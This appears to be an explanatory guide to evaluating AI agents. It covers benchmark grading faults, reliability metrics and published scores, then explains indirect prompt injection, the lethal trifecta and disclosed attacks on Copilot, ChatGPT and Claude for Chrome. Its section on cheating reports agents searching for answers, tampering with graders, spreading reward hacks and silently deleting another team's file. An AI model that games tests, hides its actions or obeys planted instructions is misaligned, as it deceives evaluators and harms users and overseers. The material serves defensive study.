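The grading errors came from how the benchmark set its accepted ranges. Its developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range they expected from those runs. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that number, and answers that differed only by rounding were marked wrong. Anthropic's example is a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. Other tasks could be read in more than one way, but their graders accepted only one reading. Kapoor's team marked eight rejected answers as correct and removed one task that depended on a dead web link. The best agents had scored about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few had done well enough to expose these faults.

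All eight corrections raised the score. Reviewing only failures can never lower it, because that misses the wrong answers that graders accept. Zhang and colleagues confirmed faults in the graders for 27 of 82 tasks from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and more of the suspected faults made graders too lenient than too strict. One grader gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

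A τ²-bench flight booking is harder to judge. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy tickets, so the test expected the agent to refuse a change. Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed customers to upgrade to a higher cabin, where tickets could be changed. It upgraded the booking and then changed the flight. The customer got the new flight, but the grader marked the trial as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution legitimate, but its system card for the model describes it as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent".

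The solution served the customer better than a refusal, but the airline might not have wanted it. The policy didn't settle whether it was allowed, so the test couldn't fairly settle that either. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out changes by any route, the model stopped using the loophole. The shop could have the same problem if it bars refunds after 30 days but lets customers exchange an old item for a new one with its own 30-day refund period. It should decide whether to allow this and write the decision into the policy before anyone writes a test for it.

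Anthropic corrected other faults in the airline tasks, which changed how the models compared. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had both scored about 70% on the original version, but on the corrected one Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. Sierra has since added fixes from Anthropic, Amazon and others to the benchmark.

### Capability and regression tests

Tests serve two purposes, which call for different pass rates. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so the developer can see whether a change helps. For the refund assistant, these might be claims involving two damaged parcels and a replacement. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so the agent should pass nearly all of them. A drop in that score means something has broken.

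Once the agent reliably solves a capability task, Anthropic moves it into the regression suite and runs it after every change. The capability suite then needs harder tasks, because improvement can't be measured with a task the agent always passes. Each fixed failure also goes into the regression suite. If the assistant once refunded the wrong line of an order, that order should stay in the tests after the developer fixes the tool, since the next model or prompt could bring the mistake back.

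## Measuring reliability and reading benchmark scores

A test suite usually produces one number, the share of trials the agent passed. A shop's refund assistant that passes 80% of trials might handle four kinds of claim perfectly and always get the fifth wrong, or it might get any claim wrong one time in five. In the first case, the shop can send the fifth kind of claim to a person. The second case is harder to contain because nobody knows beforehand which customers will get the wrong answer.

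### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

For a single task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (pass^3) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials (pass@3). A programmer who can run several attempts and keep one that works should look at pass@k. A shop whose agent serves customers should look at pass^k, because each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

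A developer has to estimate both figures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent passes a task in four runs out of five. There are ten ways to pick three of those runs, and four of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Every group of three contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. The developer then averages each estimate separately over all the tasks.

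Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add a measure called outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent passed a given task, outcome consistency is

C = mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task contributes 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. The table compares two agents that each attempted five tasks five times.

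| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Passes four tasks every time, fails the fifth every time | Passes every task four times in five |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 100% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 40% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |

Agent A's pass^3 is 80%, although 0.8³ is 51%. Raising the overall success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

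Outcome consistency is meaningful only alongside the success rate, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Using few runs also inflates the score. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They group the metrics under four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is used narrowly to mean how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does. All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

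| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent uses each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by its mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
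| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats and argument names ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − mean of (c − y)², for confidence c and result y (1 or 0) |
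| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that had one |

The predictability metrics are easy to confuse. Suppose agents A and B both state 80% confidence on every task. Both are perfectly calibrated, because they succeed 80% of the time. But their confidence doesn't help the shop decide which cases to check, and each gets a Brier score of 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. If agent A instead stated 100% on the four tasks it always passes and 0% on the fifth, its Brier score would be 1, and the shop could send a person only the cases that A would get wrong.

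The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as

S = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, gets a high safety score of 0.98, even though those violations could include a large refund to the wrong person. Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide such cases further.

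### How reliable 15 models were

Rabanser and colleagues applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent ran every task five times, with the model's randomness turned down where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o reworded each instruction five times to imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations and small errors. In other runs, software injected faults into 20% of tool calls, or changed date formats and argument names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

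Over those two years, accuracy rose steadily but reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench gives agents a small set of tools while GAIA requires them to use the open web. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

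Rewording the instructions hurt some models badly, while tool failures and changed formats hurt few. But the tool-failure test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software itself retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as failures. A shop would need a harsher test to learn how its agent handles an hour-long outage of its payment service.

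Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but on τ-bench nearly all agents remained much too confident. For most of them, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. A refund assistant's confidence is therefore a weak basis for deciding which claims a person should review, and fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount, are safer. Newer models also broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is another reason to let the shop's software calculate the amount.

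The conference version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong. The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covered two benchmarks with one harness each and used a model to judge safety violations. Turning randomness down may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The choice of metrics is partly subjective. Today's leading models came out too late to be included.

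### Whether better models will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that separate measures of reliability remain necessary as models improve, because only perfect accuracy guarantees consistency and researchers keep writing harder tests for better models. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because high accuracy forces consistency up. If an agent's overall success rate a is at least 50%, its outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. But accuracy doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are, and an agent that is right 99% of the time can still be just as confident when it is wrong.

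The accuracy an agent needs depends on its job. In *New Paper*, an article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy where mistakes have serious consequences. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach full reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. There is little evidence yet for either forecast.

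Such accuracy would also be hard to demonstrate. If an agent passes n independent trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the refund assistant fails less than 1% of the time, and about 300,000 to show that it is 99.999% accurate. The trials also have to resemble real requests. A shop can more easily limit how much money it loses from a single failure.

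### What the public benchmarks measure

Developers often choose a model by its published scores, so it helps to know what each test contains.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web browsing, files and code | Exact match with a short answer |
| BrowseComp | Finds obscure facts on the open web | Comparison with a known answer |
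| τ-bench series | Serves a simulated customer under a written policy | Mainly by the final state of the database |
| MCP-Atlas | Completes tasks with tools offered through MCP | A model judges the answer |
| Terminal-Bench | Does technical jobs, such as building Linux from source | Tests of the result |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in Python software | The project's own tests |
| OSWorld | Operates ordinary desktop programs | Scripts that inspect files and settings |

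τ-bench is the closest match to the refund assistant's task. GAIA's questions are meant to be simple for people, who get over 90% of them right. A high score on GAIA or BrowseComp is good evidence that an agent can search the web, but weaker evidence that it will apply the right clause of a 40-passage policy.

The leading models now score highly on many such tests, and their developers have moved to harder ones. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, features Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.0. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations.

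Some independent testers combine several benchmarks into an index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a coding index in which Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led with 70 points and GPT-6 Astra in Codex had 67. Each entry names the harness as well as the model, which makes the score much easier to interpret. The index also tracks cost, and GPT-6 Astra matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the price per task.

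Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index covers knowledge and reasoning as well as work with tools. Claude Fable 5.2 led it in mid-November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Scores from different dates may not be comparable. GPT-6 Astra fell from 61 points in September to about 57 in November, presumably because the tests in the index had changed.

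### Why one model can get several scores

One reason is faulty tasks, such as the 24 that the clean version of τ-bench drops from the original 50 airline tasks. An agent that handled every customer properly would score only 52% if the graders marked all 24 as failures. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration were both significantly better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, where agents had been confident in correct answers that were marked wrong.

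Removing the bad tasks leaves only 26. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is then √(0.8 × 0.2 / 26), or about 8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 15 points either side of the score. Running each task five times reduces the error from random variation between runs of the same task, but not the error from having only 26 tasks.

The harness can matter even more. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in OpenAI's own harness, but 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every provider. The higher score shows what the model can do with software built around it. The lower score is the fairer basis for comparing it with other models in the standard harness, but neither score predicts how it will do in the shop's harness.

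Even the computer that runs the test affects the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on these tasks and changed only the computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than when the software stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount.

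There were two causes. Under the strict limit, 5.8% of tasks crashed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's ability, such as a brief jump in memory use. Tripling the limit cut this to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, extra resources let the agent use methods that were impossible before. On one statistics task, some models ran out of memory installing several large software packages before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from economical agents to those that use whatever resources they have.

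The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less computing power. Giving the agent five times the memory raised its score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when demand was high, but it did not measure the change in scores.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched. By that rule, the 3-point lead in the September coding index is borderline, and the two agents also ran in different harnesses. A developer comparing two models for the refund assistant should run both on the shop's own tasks and in its own harness, with the same time and memory limits.

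### When agents cheat

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. The US standards institute NIST describes one form of this, solution contamination, in which an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates, such as a published solution it finds online. Other agents tamper with the grader or break an explicit rule.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

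The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the difference between 4% and 63% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tricking a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The run would have passed a check of free disk space. Similarly, if the shop's test counts closed cases, the refund assistant can pass by closing a case without helping the customer.

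Cheating can account for a large part of a published score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 transcripts from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but the rate without cheating was 26.1%. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. The models cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading answer files that the test software had left accessible.

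The strictest instructions against cheating listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more than before. Blocking web access and keeping the answers off the agent's machine would be more dependable, but a test of web search needs web access.

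Evaluators need to check transcripts whatever precautions they take. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to read each transcript and flag any step that went outside the task's scope or broke a stated rule. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. A low reported rate may therefore be partly due to missed cases. Kouremetis notes that an earlier NIST review found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity test.

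Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If agents share notes or keep them between tasks, a developer who finds a cheat should delete it from those notes as well as failing the trial.

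## How untrusted text can take control of an agent

The tests so far assume that nobody has tampered with what the agent reads. But a courier's note in order 4417 could contain a sentence disguised as an instruction from the shop, and the refund assistant might follow it. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. They showed that text hidden from people viewing a web page could change how Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved when it read the page.

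### How it differs from misuse by the user

Earlier research had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user, who might try to persuade the model to break its rules. In an indirect attack, the attacker needs no account and never contacts the agent. The user is usually the victim, and the agent acts with that user's permissions. One page containing planted instructions can affect everyone whose agent opens it. Banning abusive accounts doesn't help, because the account belongs to an honest user.

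Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker may only need to state a goal, because a capable model can work out the steps. The harms they listed include data theft, fraud and deliberately false summaries.

The refund assistant faces both kinds of attack because the shop hardly knows the customers who use it. A dishonest customer can press it directly for an undeserved refund, and an honest one can unknowingly pass on someone else's instructions by pasting a fake courier's message into a complaint.

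### Why models don't reliably separate instructions from data

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison, who coined the term in 2022, attributes both attacks to programs mixing trusted and untrusted text in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). David C warns against taking the comparison further. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

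Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, divide an agent's context at step t into four parts:

C_t = (C_sys-dev, C_user, C_agent,t, C_env,t)

The model's input has four parts: the developer's rules, the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and tool calls, and everything that has come back from outside. An indirect attacker can write only to the last part, but all four reach the model in the single stream of tokens described earlier.

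The role labels in that stream can be wrong, for instance when a harness labels a stranger's group-chat message as the user's request. Zhao and colleagues tested an agent called OpenClaw with five models, and commands from strangers in group chats succeeded with all five.

Even a correct label may have little influence. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put identical passages of ordinary web text under five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave it real users' messages labelled as tool output. The style of the messages outweighed the label, and the classifier assigned a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from a user.

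Ye and colleagues then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it was summarizing a web page. They used the same command each time and varied only the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. They conclude that models resist known attacks mainly by recognizing familiar patterns, which would leave them exposed to new ones. Their classifier covered four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

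However, a model's internal activity does reflect the distinction to some extent. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) presented the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. A classifier using the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, told the two apart with a score of 0.924, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored about 0.51. In this test the user's own words made the command's role clear, whereas Ye and colleagues tested text whose style contradicted its label.

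Yu and colleagues also found that this information doesn't always affect what the model does. They altered the part of Qwen's internal state that tracked the distinction and checked whether the model chose a different tool. It never did when they altered layers 8 to 16, but altering layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of 100 choices. A developer who can detect the distinction inside a model therefore can't assume that it controls the model's actions.

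*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the distance between instructions and user text inside another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rose from about 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank towards the output. The two kinds of text came from different collections, so some of the distance may reflect differences in wording. All this supports the view in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that labels and written warnings are useful but don't create a hard security boundary.

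### How untrusted text gets in

An attacker needs to plant text in only one source that the agent reads. These sources differ in who can write to them and how long planted text keeps working.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | Until someone removes the text |
| Search results | Anyone who can get a page ranked or a document indexed | As long as the search returns it |
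| E-mail and group chats | Anyone with the address, or any member of the group | One task, and again whenever the agent rereads the message |
| Files | Their authors and anyone who can edit the folder or code repository | Until someone corrects or deletes the file |
| Tool results | The tool's operator and whoever filled in the records it returns | The rest of the task, and again if the record remains |
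| Tool descriptions from MCP servers | The server's operator, or an intruder | Every task while the harness loads the description |
| Stored memory | The agent, after reading any other source | Until someone deletes the entry |
| Other agents | Their operators, everyone whose text they read, and impostors | The rest of the task, or longer if the receiving agent saves the message |

Within a task, planted text stays in the context, so a note that the refund assistant reads in the second round can affect a payment in the fourth. If the harness summarizes a long conversation, the summary may still include the planted instruction.

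People can't reliably spot planted text by looking at the source. It may be invisible on the page or, for models that read pictures, inside an image. Zhao and colleagues put attacks in e-mails, chats, online tutorials, code repositories and a to-do file on the agent's own machine. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

### Tool descriptions, memory and other agents

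A malicious tool description can influence a task even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model still reads the description. If the shop connected a courier's MCP server, a description from that server could affect how the assistant used the payment provider's refund tool. The courier could also change the description after the shop approved it, because the harness periodically fetches the list of tools again.

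*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) classes this as a supply-chain risk, because agents load outside tools while running and often trust them without checking. A legitimate server can also pass on an attacker's text. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants text in the data behind a GitHub tool. The tool's output then appears to recommend further steps, and the agent carries them out with its own access rights.

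If an agent saves malicious text to its memory, deleting the original document does not remove it. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and was still influencing its answers weeks later. A saved note may also look more trustworthy than the web page it came from, because the agent wrote it and may not have recorded the source.

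Messages from other agents create a similar problem. A subagent that has read a planted page may return a summary containing the attacker's instruction, and the main agent can't see where the instruction came from. If agents don't verify one another's identity, an attacker can also impersonate one of them. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an e-mail assistant that can read and send messages could spread planted text from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm.

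### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data, and called them the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the agent collects the private data, and the outward channel delivers it to the attacker. Besides using a messaging tool, an agent can leak data by requesting a web address, loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

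Willison lists many commercial products in which researchers had demonstrated such leaks, and notes that the vendors usually fixed them by closing the outward channel. Vendors can't do this for people who assemble their own sets of tools, as MCP encourages. Each tool may look harmless when they add it, so someone has to check the whole set.

The refund assistant has all three capabilities. It can look up orders with names and addresses, read customers' complaints and couriers' notes, and send e-mail. If the model chooses the recipient, planted text in one order could cause the assistant to e-mail another customer's details to a stranger.

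The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can do serious damage without sending out private data, for example by issuing wrong refunds, deleting orders or changing delivery addresses. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third capability to include changing state, meaning altering anything outside the conversation. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but he later added the objection that Meta's scheme treats an agent as safe if it reads untrusted text and can change state but has no access to private data or sensitive systems, even though those two capabilities are enough to cause harm.

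An attacker can also mislead a user through an agent that cannot change anything. Planted text might make the assistant tell a customer that a valid claim has expired. The customer would lose $38 even though no data left the system and no record changed.

### Misusing someone else's authority

Long before language models, security specialists knew part of this problem as the confused deputy, a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A courier can't issue the shop's refunds, but the refund assistant can. If a courier's note causes a refund, the payment service receives a valid request from an authorized program, so checking the assistant's password or access token would reveal nothing wrong.

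Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, for instance by making it check whom it is acting for. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", because no such fix can be complete when planted text can influence which action the model chooses. At worst, an attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

Passing credentials between agents increases the damage an attacker could do. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a programming assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a coordinating agent that should have few rights. An attacker who can send requests to the coordinating agent can then delete a private code repository or make it public.

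### What the refund assistant could lose

Suppose the shop connects its payment provider's MCP server, adds web search, lets the assistant save notes and uses a second agent to summarize long complaints.

| Source of text | Who controls it | What could be lost | Permission that makes the loss possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer, or the author of any pasted text | Money, through refunds the policy doesn't allow | Issuing refunds without approval |
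| Notes in the order record | Courier staff and anyone else who can add notes | Customers' names, addresses and purchases | Reading any order and e-mailing any address |
| Policy documents | Employees, and suppliers whose documents the shop imports | Money on every claim that the altered rule covers | Paying claims on the basis of retrieved text alone |
| Payment server's descriptions and results | The provider, or an intruder in its systems | Order details, or money through wrong refunds | Sending order details to the server and issuing refunds |
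| Web pages | Site owners and people who post there | Customer data, through the web addresses the assistant requests | Opening any web address while holding order data |
| Saved notes | The assistant, after reading any other source | Money or data in later customers' cases | Writing notes that later tasks load |
| Second agent's summary | Its operator and everyone whose text it read | Money, or a customer's valid claim | Deciding claims without checking the original complaint |

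The refund tool pays only the card used to buy the item, so someone who plants a courier's note can make the shop lose money but can collect it only if the refund is for their own order. Dishonest customers have the clearest motive to seek refunds, while outsiders are more likely to want customer data. The shop can't inspect every note and web page, but it controls every permission in the last column.

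### Where these risks fall in OWASP's list

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has one for agents. The current edition, which OWASP (2025) labels "2026", dates from 9 December 2025 and draws on input from more than 100 specialists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the ten risks, and the examples below apply them to the shop.

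| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A courier's note turns a refund task into a search for customer data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The assistant uses its ordinary refund tool to pay invalid claims |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | A low-privilege agent obtains and uses the assistant's payment token |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A connected MCP server supplies a malicious tool description |
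| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Planted text leads an agent with a code tool to run a harmful program |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | A false refund rule enters the saved notes |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An impostor sends the assistant a forged summary |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One agent's false fraud alert makes others block valid refunds |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An employee approves a bad refund because the assistant reports that it checked the policy |
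| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its task and conceals what it did |

One attack can fall under several entries. A malicious tool description (ASI04) might change the assistant's goal (ASI01) and lead it to misuse the refund tool (ASI02). The problems in the last three entries can also occur without an attacker, since a model's own mistake can set off a chain of failures or mislead an employee.

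In August 2026, OWASP's separate list of risks for applications built on language models still ranked prompt injection first, although Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that there had been few incidents. A high rank on such a list is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack happens.

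## What has gone wrong in deployed agents

Researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can make widely used agents leak private data. They usually reported the flaws privately, and in most cases the vendor fixed them before any known theft. Most of the confirmed damage in the cases below came from agents that no outsider had hijacked.

### Two leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the e-mails, chats and files that the employee can open. An outsider can add to this material by sending an e-mail. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that one such e-mail could make Copilot pass private data to an attacker. The company named the attack EchoLeak.

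*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When an employee asked about a subject that the e-mail mentioned, Copilot's search retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents. The instructions led Copilot to put private details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically. The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for outgoing links and its list of approved websites.

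EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victims. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft classed the flaw as critical but found no evidence that attackers had used it, and customers had nothing to install. Victims would have seen little sign of an attack, though, because it kept Copilot from mentioning the e-mail in its answer.

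Willison (2025) noted that a dozen products had already shown leaks of this kind before EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral understate the earlier work when they describe such attacks as largely theoretical until then. Unlike EchoLeak, those earlier leaks typically required the user to click a link.

Microsoft has since made Copilot remove certain links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly lets customers exclude outside messages from some answers. But an assistant that summarizes an inbox has to read what outsiders send. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a second attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web reported that it combined three faults, and that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed e-mails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft fixed those faults too. The first fix had blocked one way of getting data out,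 but Copilot could still reach the same kinds of data.

### Three flaws in ChatGPT's connected accounts

ChatGPT can read a user's e-mail, calendar and stored files once the user connects those accounts. In 2025, the security company Radware found that an attacker could use Deep Research, ChatGPT's agent for long research tasks, to extract data from a connected Gmail account. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 3 September and that Radware had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

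Soon after the fix, Radware found more attacks, which it called ZombieAgent, that worked through ChatGPT's connections to other apps. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* says some of these attacks could persist after the first task or spread to other people. OpenAI patched the vulnerabilities on 16 December.

Zenity Labs found a different weakness in 2026, in the part of ChatGPT that lets employees build their own agents. A single malicious link could create an agent in the employee's workspace, with its own instructions, schedule and tools. The agent could use accounts the employee had already connected, and the attacker could then send it tasks by e-mail. SecurityWeek dates the disclosure to 4 June and OpenAI's fix to 8 June. OpenAI removed the part of the link that made the attack possible and detected no abuse, according to TechRadar's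 *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. The fix stops anyone from creating an agent this way, but it wouldn't by itself delete one that already existed.

### A browser assistant that accepted forged clicks

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, covers all four. One of the attacks involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which works in a browser where the user has already logged in to other services. Three of the extension's nine built-in tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

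A user normally starts one of these tasks by clicking, but Manifold Security found that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click. Any other extension with permission to run scripts on Anthropic's website could therefore start the task. The attacker couldn't add text, so this was closer to the confused deputy problem than to an ordinary prompt injection. The attack worked with all three Claude models the extension offered, because the fault was in the software around the model.

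Manifold only demonstrated the attack. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without approval. Manifold scored the attack's severity at 9.6 out of 10 in that mode, up from 7.7 by default. A second flaw let a setting in the extension's web address turn off all approvals, though outsiders had no direct way to change that setting.

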